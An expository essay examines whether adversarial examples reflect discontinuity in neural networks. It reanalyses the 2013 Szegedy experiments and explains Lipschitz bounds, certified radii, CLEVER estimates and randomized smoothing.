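Text is more obviously discrete than stored pictures are, because there is no string halfway between "apples" and "bananas". A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the map from strings to scores is trivially continuous, as it is for stored pictures. But the layers after the embedding table accept any vectors of the right length, including ones that correspond to no token.

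In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked the pretrained model Llama 3 whether a certain fruit was red, replacing the fruit's name with a point on the line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". As they moved the point from "apples" to "bananas", the answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked for the fruit's most common colour, the answer partway along was green. In another experiment they gave each token a "duration", normally 1, which multiplies its weight in the attention average. As they reduced the durations of four repetitions of the word "apple", the model's count of the fruits fell from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1.

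The layer-by-layer proof guarantees that the probabilities vary continuously along such a line, but it would allow a very steep change halfway along, as in tanh(1000x). Marro and colleagues found that the change is gradual and that the answers in between are sensible.

A language model with continuous scores for the next token can still produce text that changes abruptly with its input embeddings. To write a sentence, the model picks one token, adds it to the input, and runs again. If it always picks the most probable token, the choice is a label map and can flip at a tie, after which the rest of the text may be completely different.

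### Rounding

A computer evaluates the network's formula only approximately. Single-precision arithmetic keeps 24 binary digits, so the numbers it can store just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. If we think of the program as rounding every real input to the nearest storable number, then it computes a step function, which stays constant over tiny intervals and jumps between them. In this sense every running network is discontinuous, as is even a simple program that doubles a number.

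Rounding steps are far too small to account for adversarial examples. Errors build up over many layers, but they normally remain tiny next to a score gap of several units, so rounding can flip a label only when the gap is already close to zero. Steps are larger in coarser formats such as bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models. It keeps 8 binary digits, so its spacing just above 1 is about 0.008, some 65,000 times wider than in the 32-bit format. Even with steps that large, rounding would be an unlikely explanation for the 2013 results, because Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered pictures also fooled networks with different layers or different training data. Those networks had different weights, so their rounding errors would have fallen in different places.

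## What the 2013 experiments can and cannot show

The digit classifiers and AlexNet have continuous score functions, so jumps in the scores cannot explain their errors on adversarial examples. We can still use the experiments to measure how much a picture has to change before its label changes, and the size of that change lets us estimate how steep the scores are.

### Models and distances

Szegedy and colleagues took most of their measurements on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images of handwritten digits. They trained six classifiers on it. Three are linear, with no hidden units, and differ only in λ, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Two have two hidden layers of sigmoid units, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth has one layer of 400 sigmoid units, which they first trained as an autoencoder (a network that learns to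 reproduce its input) and then froze while training a softmax classifier on top. For photographs, they used AlexNet and QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters trained on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube.

For each picture, they searched for the shortest perturbation in L2 norm that produced a chosen wrong label. They report its size as a root-mean-square distortion,

√( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n ),

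where n is the number of pixel values. This is the L2 norm divided by √n, so it describes the typical change to one pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and √784 = 28, so multiplying a distortion by 28 gives the L2 distance.

The table lists the average distortion at which each model got every training digit wrong. The last two columns give the error on training digits after adding random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or 0.3 instead.

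| Model | Training error | Test error | Average distortion | L2 distance | Error, noise 0.1 | Error, noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Sigmoid, 100 + 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 | 0% | 5% |
| Sigmoid, 200 + 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 | 0% | 4.3% |
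| Autoencoder, 400 units | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The average distortion on AlexNet was 0.006508 over 64 randomly chosen photographs, about a tenth of the MNIST values. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper "ostrich". For QuocNet, Szegedy and colleagues trained a car detector on the network's last layer and showed altered images of cars that it failed to detect, but they don't report how large the distortions were.

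These distances are upper limits for the networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind find a perturbation that works, but a shorter one may exist. For a linear classifier, the search is convex, so the method can find the true minimum for its target label. The networks may therefore be somewhat more fragile than the table suggests. AlexNet probably is too, since "ostrich" is unlikely to have been the nearest wrong class for most of those photographs.

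### Smooth models were fooled too

All six digit classifiers are infinitely differentiable, because affine maps, sigmoids and softmax have derivatives of every order. The first three compute their scores with affine functions of the form w·x + b. Yet the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay needed a distortion of 0.062, between the 0.058 and 0.065 of the two sigmoid networks. A distortion of about 0.06 is therefore not evidence that a classifier is discontinuous.

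The linear classifiers were much less accurate, though, getting 7.4% to 20% of new digits wrong, against about 1.6% for the sigmoid networks. It isn't surprising that a model that never learned the digits well is easy to fool, and accurate networks might be fragile for some other reason, possibly their nonlinearity. So high nonlinearity remains a possible explanation. The comparison doesn't support discontinuity, because the sigmoid networks were both accurate and smooth. The table also can't separate accuracy from fragility, since stronger weight decay raised both the error and the distortion.

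Szegedy and colleagues state their main result as a contrast with kernel methods, but they tested no kernel method. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, Shalizi asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and suggested trying a support vector machine, a standard kernel method. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Biggio and colleagues with showing independently that small perturbations could fool support vector machines as well as neural networks, so the contrast with kernel methods was doubtful from the start.

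### What random noise shows

Noise of standard deviation 0.1 is larger than the adversarial distortion of either sigmoid network, and neither made a single error on the noisy training digits. At 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, they got 5% and 4.3% wrong. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits with noise of standard deviation 1, which a person can hardly read. The accuracy on these was still 51%. (Shalizi's notes give the noise level for that result as 0.1, but the caption has 1, and no model in the table made anything like 49% errors at 0.1.)

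Shalizi was clearly right to conclude that the structure of the perturbation matters as well as its size. Szegedy and colleagues went further, describing adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. The word suggests small holes scattered through a region of correct labels, as one might expect from a very irregular function.

A flat boundary would produce much the same pattern. Suppose the boundary is a plane at an L2 distance of 1.7 from a digit. Noise of standard deviation σ in each of 784 pixels has a total length of about 28σ, but most of that length is parallel to the plane. Perpendicular to the plane, the noise moves the digit by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

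- At σ = 0.1 the total length is 2.8, further than the plane, but the plane is 17 standard deviations away and the noise practically never crosses it.
- At σ = 0.3 the plane is almost six standard deviations away, so only digits much closer to a boundary than average are at risk.
- At σ = 1 it is 1.7 standard deviations away, and a digit may have several such boundaries around it, so errors become common.

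The region beyond the plane is half of the space rather than a pocket. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find, but that random perturbations are rarely adversarial unless they are large. The same is true of the linear classifiers.

### Transfer between models

Szegedy and colleagues also tested the digits they had altered to fool one model on the other models. Those made for the larger sigmoid network fooled the smaller one, which had made no errors on the original training digits, 20.3% of the time. The rate in the other direction was only 6.6%. Some of the other high error rates do not show transfer. Digits altered to fool the smaller sigmoid network produced a 21.1% error in the linear classifier with λ = 1, which already got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong. Digits made for that linear classifier fooled the sigmoid networks almost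 half the time, but their distortion was 0.14, more than twice what was needed to fool those networks directly.

A second experiment was better controlled. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third on the second half. They then altered test digits to fool the first network, with an average distortion of 0.062. These digits fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9%, while noise of about the same size led to errors of 2.6% and 2.4%. So the effect across training sets was small at first. When they stretched the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1 without changing their direction, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, against less than 3% for noise of that size. (The printed formula divides by the L2 norm, which would shorten the perturbations, but the table's labels show that they meant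 the root-mean-square.)

Stretching the perturbations increased their L2 size from about 1.7 to 2.8, and they still fooled the first network every time. If that network's errors lay in tiny isolated pockets, perturbations stretched by two-thirds should often have passed through them and restored the correct label. The other two networks also mislabelled all of their own stretched examples. The mislabelled regions therefore seem fairly deep, at least in the directions of the attack, and different networks partly share those directions.

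This is hard to reconcile with the paper's closing conjecture that the set of adversarial examples has extremely low probability but is "dense (much like the rational numbers)". A set is dense if every point has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. The rational numbers are dense on the line, although their total length is zero. The adversarial examples of a continuous network are neither dense nor zero in volume. If the score gap at a digit is 10, continuity guarantees a ball around the digit in which the gap stays positive, and this ball contains no adversarial examples. If the gap at an altered digit is −1, there is likewise a ball of other mislabelled digits around it, so the set has positive volume.

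When Shalizi's reading group discussed the conjecture, Martin Azizyan pointed out that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of pictures without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed but wished "good luck" to anyone trying to prove that adversarial dogs form such a set. They do not if the classifier's scores are continuous, but the measurements do fit the looser claim that nearly every test picture has an adversarial example close by.

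### How steep the scores had to be

To get a slope from a distance, we also need the score gap, which Szegedy and colleagues did not report. We assume it was 10, which corresponds to a confident prediction because softmax then makes the correct class e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the runner-up.

AlexNet's input is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 150,528 and √n is about 388. The distortion of 0.006508 therefore corresponds to an L2 distance of 388 × 0.006508, or about 2.5. Over that distance, the gap of 10 had to shrink by an average of only about 4 per unit. With a gap of 2, the rate would be 0.8. If n is the number of pixels rather than colour values, the distance is about 1.5 and the rate for a gap of 10 is about 7. Some versions of AlexNet use 227 by 227 pixels, which hardly changes these results.

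For the sigmoid networks on MNIST, the L2 distances are 1.6 and 1.8, so the same assumed gap requires slopes of roughly 6.2 and 5.5. Both are much smaller than the slope of tanh(1000x) at zero, which is 1,000.

Tiny changes to 150,528 values add up to a considerable L2 distance, so the slope can be only 4 even though nobody can see the change. If we measured AlexNet's perturbation by its root-mean-square size instead, the same fall of 10 would give a slope of about 1,500. Whether the network counts as steep therefore depends on how we measure distance, and the L2 norm that Szegedy and colleagues minimised makes it look fairly gentle.

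The figure of 4 is also meaningful only relative to the gap of 10, because rescaling the scores changes both numbers without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues give this freedom to rescale as a reason to study the distance to the boundary directly.

The paper reports only the mean distortion, so some pictures may have had adversarial examples much closer than 2.5. The slope is also an average, taken along the path from the original picture to the altered one. The gap may have fallen steadily, or it may have stayed near 10 for most of the way and then dropped sharply.

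### Why no list of examples can prove a jump

Even exact scores for every picture from 2013 would fit some continuous function, as the first section noted without proof. To build one, take any finite list of different pictures x₁, …, x_k and the values y₁, …, y_k of one score. For each pair, divide the difference in score by the distance between the pictures, and let L be the largest result. L is finite because the list is finite and no two pictures coincide. Now define

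F(x) = the smallest of the values yᵢ + L · ‖x − xᵢ‖.

Each term is an upward-opening cone with slope L and its tip at one data point. The minimum of several functions with Lipschitz constant L also has Lipschitz constant at most L, so F is continuous. It also passes through every data point. At x₁, for example, the first cone equals y₁, and every other cone equals yᵢ + L · ‖x₁ − xᵢ‖, which is at least y₁ by the choice of L. If there are several scores, we can build one such function for each. The construction goes back to McShane's *Extension of range of functions* (1934).

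In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) assigned random labels to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 until it reproduced 99.96% of the labels. Fitting even random labels required neither jumps nor a slope above 1, though the gaps between the network's class scores may have been very small.

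Consider a single adversarial pair with a gap of 10 at the original picture and −0.1 at a distance of 2.5. At least three kinds of function fit it:

- a straight line that falls at about 4 per unit all the way;
- a function that stays at 10 until the last hundredth of a unit and then drops with a slope of about 1,000;
- a function that stays at 10 and then jumps.

A measurement halfway would distinguish the straight line from the other two. To distinguish the steep drop from the jump, we would have to measure inside the last hundredth of a unit. If the gap still seemed to change all at once there, it could still be a drop a hundred times narrower. Proving a jump by measurement would take an endless sequence of pairs whose distances shrink to zero while their scores stay a fixed amount apart. Finitely many measurements can't prove continuity either, since the function could jump somewhere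 between them.

Distances to the boundary don't reveal jumps in practice either. Von Berg and colleagues trained MNIST networks with step activations, whose score functions are discontinuous, and estimated the average L2 distance at which an attack changed the label. That distance grew with network width, as it did in their continuous networks.

An adversarial pair does prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. By definition, the constant on any region that contains both pictures is at least the change in output divided by the distance between them. For the pair above, the score gap has a local Lipschitz constant of at least 10.1/2.5, or about 4. The gap is the difference between two scores that can move in opposite directions, so it can change up to √2 times as fast as the full list of scores does in L2 norm. The constant for the full list is therefore at least about 2.9.

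If a better attack finds the same change in output at a tenth of the distance, the lower bound on the slope becomes ten times larger. But a failed search does not set an upper bound, since the attack may have missed a steeper direction. An upper bound has to come from the weights, and the bounds that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet's layers allow slopes far greater than 4.

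## Lipschitz bounds, global and local

Szegedy and colleagues calculate the most that each layer of AlexNet can amplify a perturbation. Every layer's limit is finite, so the whole network has a finite Lipschitz bound, even though they describe neural networks as "fairly discontinuous". Later researchers used the same idea to produce certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation below a certain size can change a label.

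### The 2013 bound

Most of AlexNet's layers compute max(0, Wx + b). The ReLU, max(0, ·), never enlarges a change, so such a layer stretches a perturbation by at most a factor of ‖W‖, the largest singular value of W. If W triples the first coordinate and halves the second, its singular values are 3 and 0.5, so ‖W‖ is 3.

Standard software finds this number for a fully connected layer. Convolutions are harder because their full matrices can be enormous. AlexNet's first layer turns 150,528 numbers into 290,400, so its matrix would have about 44 billion entries. Szegedy and colleagues used the Fourier transform instead. A convolution turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of the same frequency, although the layer's stride mixes small groups of frequencies. They could therefore treat each group separately, using a matrix of only 96 by 48 for the first layer. The layer's bound is the largest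 singular value of any of these matrices.

If one layer stretches a perturbation by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁L₂. The paper lists a bound for each layer, and the product of these bounds is a bound for the whole network.

| Layer | Bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
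| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The table leaves out normalisation and pooling. For a normalisation layer of the form x/(c + ‖x‖²)^γ, Szegedy and colleagues give the bound c^(−γ). AlexNet used a constant of 2 and an exponent of 0.75, which makes this about 0.6, so leaving it out does not understate the network's bound. They give max-pooling a bound of 1, which is correct only if the pooling windows do not overlap. AlexNet's windows are three wide and two apart, so a single value can be the largest in four windows at once. A change in that value then appears four times in the output, which doubles the L2 norm of the change. With three pooling layers, the bound that allows for overlap is up to eight times larger, or about 6.3 million, which is still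 finite.

Szegedy and colleagues caution that large bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, whereas small bounds guarantee that none do. For example, if the score gap is 10 + sin(1000x), its slope reaches 1,000, but the gap never falls below 9, so the label never changes. The guarantee for small bounds also requires that the score gaps not be small, a condition they leave out.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) blame the vulnerability to adversarial examples partly on the "non-Lipschitzness of typical neural networks" and cite the 2013 paper among their sources. In the literal sense, AlexNet is Lipschitz, as is any finite network made of affine maps, ReLU and pooling, though dot-product self-attention is not. They explain the term as small movements of the input producing large movements in the network's features, so they seem to mean only that the Lipschitz constant is large.

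### Why the product overstates the slope

Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. AlexNet would reach its product bound of 792,792 only if a perturbation left every layer pointing exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and ReLU let all of it through. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, call the product bound "highly conservative". With an assumed gap of 10, the adversarial pairs give a lower bound of about 3, so the true constant could lie anywhere in a range of more than five orders of magnitude.

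*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) shows that the product of the layers' bounds can be too large even for a simple function. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second adds the two results. In L2 norm, each layer has a bound of √2, so the product is 2, though the absolute value never changes by more than x does.

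No choice of weights lets a ReLU network represent the absolute value function with layer bounds whose product equals the function's true Lipschitz constant of 1. Huster and colleagues prove this for the max norm by adding the total change in a function's slope along a line to the sizes of its slope at the two far ends. For the absolute value, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so the total is 4. A ReLU network whose layer bounds multiply to k can reach a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. The true constant of sin(x) is also 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite k is enough to follow it along the whole line. Penalising the product during training therefore penalises changes in slope as well as steepness.

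Replacing ReLU with a different activation avoids the problem, at least for the absolute value. In 2019, Anil and colleagues proposed sorting the numbers within a network in small groups instead of setting the negative ones to zero. To compute the absolute value of x this way, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, the activation sorts them in descending order, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both layers have an L2 bound of 1, and sorting never increases the distance between two lists, so the product of the bounds is also 1. The looseness that Huster and colleagues found is therefore partly a property of ReLU and doesn't count against Lipschitz bounds in general.

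### From a slope to a safe distance

Let g(x) be the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", and suppose that g has a local Lipschitz constant L within distance R of a cat picture x. For any perturbation δ no longer than R,

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L, so no perturbation shorter than both g(x)/L and R can make "dog" overtake "cat". With more than two classes, we repeat the calculation for each wrong class and take the smallest result, which is a *certified radius* for the picture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for differentiable classifiers and extends it to ReLU networks, which have kinks.

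Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 5 and "ship" by 8, and that within a distance of 1 the two gaps have Lipschitz constants of 20 and 40. The radius is 5/20 = 0.25 for "dog" and 8/40 = 0.2 for "ship". The certified radius is the smaller of the two, so "ship" determines it even though "dog" is the runner-up.

If we know only the constant L of the full list of scores, we have to divide the gap by √2 · L, because two scores can move in opposite directions. For AlexNet with an assumed gap of 10, the 2013 product gives a certified radius of

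10 / (1.414 × 792,792) ≈ 0.000009.

Changing a single colour value by one of its 255 steps moves the picture an L2 distance of about 0.004, roughly 440 times the certified radius. The certificate is valid, but it covers no stored picture other than the original.

A certified radius is a lower limit on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. When the gap is 10 + sin(1000x), the certified radius at x = 0 is 0.01, but the true distance is infinite. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove that for any chosen values, some classifier has a larger gap at a point, a smaller loss, and a larger local Lipschitz constant around it. They correctly conclude that a confident prediction can hide an unstable neighbourhood, but K + sin(ωx) satisfies their theorem for large enough K and ω without having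 any adversarial examples. The theorem shows that the gap at a point does not limit the slope around it, and one needs both to judge a picture's safety.

A classifier can even be robust without having a Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that switches its output abruptly halfway between two training points with different labels. The jump means that no Lipschitz constant exists, but neither point has an adversarial example closer than half the distance to the other, which is the most robustness the two points allow. AlexNet, by contrast, is Lipschitz but vulnerable to adversarial examples.

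### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling the scores changes their slopes and the gaps between them in the same proportion, so it does not change labels or certified radii. Multiplying every score by 100, for example, makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times larger without making any picture more vulnerable to attack. We can therefore judge whether a constant of 792,792 is large only by comparing it with the gaps.

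It also follows that a small constant doesn't by itself protect a network. Dividing all of AlexNet's scores by 792,792 reduces the product of its layer bounds to 1. A gap of 10 between two scores shrinks to about 0.000013, but the scores stay in the same order, so the network still classifies the same altered photographs as "ostrich".

The scale does matter during training, because the usual loss depends on the absolute size of the gaps. Suppose two pictures of different classes are a distance of 4 apart. If the list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between the two classes' scores can change by at most √2 × 4, or about 5.7, between the pictures. Splitting that change evenly gives a gap of 2.8 at the first picture and −2.8 at the second, which softmax turns into a confidence of about 94% for each. Training can't raise the confidence for both pictures above that, even if they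 look clearly different.

Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, compared the two ways of changing the scale. They looked for the scale at which a network is best calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. When they trained separate networks under different limits, the best limit was about 32. When they took a finished network with a limit of 1 and multiplied its scores, the best multiplier was about 1.85. The two numbers should have agreed if the limit only set the scale, but they differed, mainly because the network trained under the limit of 1 was much less accurate. Rescaling a finished network doesn't change its certified radii, but training under a different limit produces a different function.

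Their method uses calibration to choose the limit. After each pass through the training data, it loosens the limit if the network is underconfident and tightens it if the network is overconfident. Four runs with different starting limits converged to the same value. Chiron and colleagues regard this value as a principled compromise, though it is not obvious why the limit that gives good calibration should also give the best balance between accuracy and robustness.

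### One slope for everything, or one per picture

Shalizi rightly objects in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* that the Lipschitz constant is a global property. The steepest slope may lie among pictures of static or among inputs with impossible pixel values such as −50. Suppose the score gap has a slope of at most 2 near every photograph but a slope of 1,000 somewhere in the static. A cat photograph with a gap of 5 is then safe to a distance of about 2.5, but the global constant lets us certify only 0.005.

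A global bound is practical because it covers every possible picture, so it only has to be computed once. After that, each new picture requires only its score gap. This works well if the designer keeps every layer's bound small from the start, for example by making the weight matrices orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its bound is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to produce such matrices, including the Cayley transform, which turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹.

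For a network trained without such precautions, a local constant is more informative. Within a ball, it equals the largest gradient norm. (At a kink, Weng and colleagues use the steepest one-sided slope. For perturbations measured in the max norm, the gradient's norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.) This maximum is hard to find, even though the gradient at any single point is easy to compute.

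Virmaux and Scaman (2018), cited by Xu and Sivaranjani, proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so every known exact method becomes impractically slow on large networks in the worst case. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. Once we fix which units are on, the network is linear and its slope is easy to compute. But 500 units have up to 2⁵⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, and we need the steepest pattern that some input actually produces. Practical methods therefore either estimate the constant or compute an upper bound.

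### Estimating the local slope by sampling

Weng and colleagues built an estimate that they call CLEVER. For a picture and a chosen wrong class, it works as follows.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the picture, compute the gradient of the score gap at each, and keep the largest norm.
2. Repeat this 500 times, for 512,000 gradients in all and 500 maxima.
3. Fit a probability distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the local Lipschitz constant.
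4. Divide the score gap by this constant, and cap the result at 5.

Extreme value theory justifies the fit. The maxima of large samples tend towards one of three families of distributions, if they converge at all, much as sums of many random numbers tend towards a bell curve. The slopes in the ball have a finite maximum, so Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end. For nearly all of their pictures, a statistical test did not reject this family.

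They then compared the result with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong method for finding short perturbations. For three networks trained on ImageNet photographs, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target, the average L2 distances were:

| Network | Distance at which the attack succeeded | CLEVER radius | Pictures whose CLEVER radius exceeded the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
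| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

The averages look reassuring because they are below the attack distances but not far below. The last column is less reassuring. With the least likely class as the target, the estimated radius was larger than the attack distance for 25% of the Inception-v3 pictures. In those cases an adversarial example lies inside the supposedly safe ball, so the estimate is wrong. Weng and colleagues reply that the overshoot was small. That is a fair defence of CLEVER as a measure of robustness, but CLEVER cannot serve as a certificate if its radius can be too large.

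An older method by Wood and Zhang did much worse. Instead of gradients, it measures slopes between pairs of sampled points. On a convolutional network for MNIST digits, it implied an average safe distance of 9.6, while the attack succeeded at 2.0.

Sampling misses steep places for much the same reason that random noise misses adversarial examples. In a ball with n dimensions, the share of the volume within a fraction t of the radius is tⁿ, which is about 0.0000003 for n = 150,528 and t = 0.9999. If the 512,000 points are uniform in the ball, as Weng and colleagues describe, then most likely all of them lie more than 4.999 from the picture, while the attack succeeded at a distance of about 0.6. CLEVER would then be measuring slopes in a thin shell far outside the region that matters, and its rough agreement with the attack would suggest that typical slopes do not vary much with distance.

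Asante and colleagues use a measurement that takes less computation. They divide the change in the network's scores between a training picture and a flipped, shifted or partly erased copy by the distance between the two. Again, the result can underestimate the local constant of any region that contains both, but cannot exceed it. They use it to rank the pictures in each training batch and choose the 20–30% for which they generate adversarial examples, and they report robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of existing methods. The copies are often much further from the picture than an adversarial example would be, so the accuracy results are better evidence that the ranking is useful than that it measures slopes near the picture.

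### Proving a bound on the local slope

An upper bound has to cover every point in the ball, including points that nobody samples. A ReLU unit's slope is always between 0 and 1, and in a small enough region we can often show that the unit stays on or stays off, which fixes its slope at 1 or 0. For example, the two-unit network for the absolute value has a product bound of 2. But if x stays between 0.5 and 1.5, max(0, x) is on and max(0, −x) is off, so the network is linear on that interval with a slope of exactly 1.

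Xu and Sivaranjani apply this idea to deep fully connected networks. An earlier method, LipSDP, obtains a proven bound by putting the slope limits of all units into one large optimisation problem, but the problem becomes unmanageable as layers are added. Their version breaks it into a chain of small problems, one per layer, so the work grows in proportion to the depth. At each layer, they use their results for earlier layers to narrow the range of inputs that each unit can receive. A narrower range gives tighter slope limits, which they pass on to the next layer. The result is a strict upper bound that approaches the norm of the gradient matrix at a point, the best possible value, as the region shrinks towards that point. They also report that the bounds closely match the networks' robustness, as one would expect if the local slope, and not merely the global one, determines the distance to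 an adversarial example.

Choosing the size of the region involves a compromise, because a certificate cannot extend beyond the region where the slope bound holds, but a larger region can have a larger constant. Suppose the gap is 5 and the proven constant is 10 within a radius of 0.1, 15 within 0.3, and 25 within 0.5. With the smallest region, the certified radius is only 0.1, because the region ends there, even though 5/10 is 0.5. With the largest, it is 5/25 = 0.2. With the middle one, it is 0.3, because 5/15 is slightly more than that. Finding the best certificate therefore requires trying several regions. If a network's slope is gentle near the picture but steep a little further out, the certified radius may still be small.

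### Whether the classes leave enough room

If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog could have almost identical pixels, an accurate classifier would need either a steep slope or tiny gaps, and adversarial examples would be unavoidable. David Choi, a member of Shalizi's reading group, suggested something similar. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body is close to its surface, so most points may be close to some decision boundary unless the margin between the classes is very large.

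Image classes seem to lie far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Barati and colleagues took their evidence for this separation from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), in which Yang and colleagues measured four image datasets and proved that such a classifier exists for data separated in this way. The classifier, like the cat-and-dog score in the first section, uses the distance to the nearest picture of each class. If different classes are always at least 2r apart, dividing these distances by r gives functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, and no perturbation shorter than r changes the label. To show that networks can represent such functions, Yang and colleagues also trained networks that were accurate and robust on some of these datasets.

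Huster and colleagues made a similar argument using L2 distances. For 95% of the pictures, the nearest picture of another class is at least 4.06 away on MNIST and 4.58 away on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A classifier could in principle be safe on those pictures against changes of up to half those distances, about 2.0 and 2.3. Weng and colleagues found that the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled an ordinary convolutional network at an average distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.195 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network came fairly close to the possible 2.0 and the CIFAR-10 network fell short of 2.3 by a factor of about twelve, but neither shortfall is due to the classes touching.

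Huster and colleagues admit that the function in their proof would probably do badly on new pictures, since it is a collection of cones around the training examples and is zero everywhere else. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) extends this objection with a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can always find a perfectly accurate linear one, because the label is the sign of one coordinate. It argues that these two facts don't imply that a learner could find the robust classifier from the same data. Similarly, people are accurate and unaffected by tiny perturbations, so a robust classifier of photographs exists, but learning one may take far more data than the usual training sets contain.

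I think the most plausible reading of the evidence on separation is that fitting the data does not require networks to be steep relative to the gaps between classes, but ordinary training does little to prevent it.

### What certified networks achieve

*Certified accuracy* at a distance ε is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Chiron and colleagues point out that it is a lower bound on the network's true accuracy against adversarial examples within ε. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that the network is fragile or that the proof gives too small a radius.

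Certified networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST while penalising the product of its layer bounds. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped enlarging the radii, which stayed well below what the distances between digits would allow. The certificates were about as weak on the training digits as on new ones, so the network was failing to fit even the training data with large enough gaps, rather than failing to generalise. This is consistent with their result about the absolute value. Adding layers helped only slightly. A tighter bound that treats two layers together did better, though it still overestimates the slope when two units can never be on at the same time.

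Newer designs have reduced this handicap by using orthogonal layers and adjusting the scale of the scores in the loss. In 2026, Chiron and colleagues still presented the limit on the slope as a choice between robustness and accuracy, and they tested on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The language models that Newhouse and colleagues trained under a tight bound lost nearly half their accuracy at predicting tokens.

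*Randomized smoothing* does not require knowing the network's slope. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, has the network label each copy, and takes the most common label. The probability that a noisy copy receives a given label is a continuous function of the original picture, even though the network's labels change abruptly. For example, suppose a classifier of single numbers switches from "dog" to "cat" at x = 0. With σ = 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises gradually from 0 to 1 as x increases, with a maximum slope of about 0.8.

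Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard formula for the certified radius,

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. This is again a gap divided by a Lipschitz constant. The quantity σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance for each label, so the gap between two of them changes by at most 2. In the example, "cat" has a probability of 0.9 at x = 0.64, and the formula gives a radius of 0.64, which is exactly the distance to the switch.

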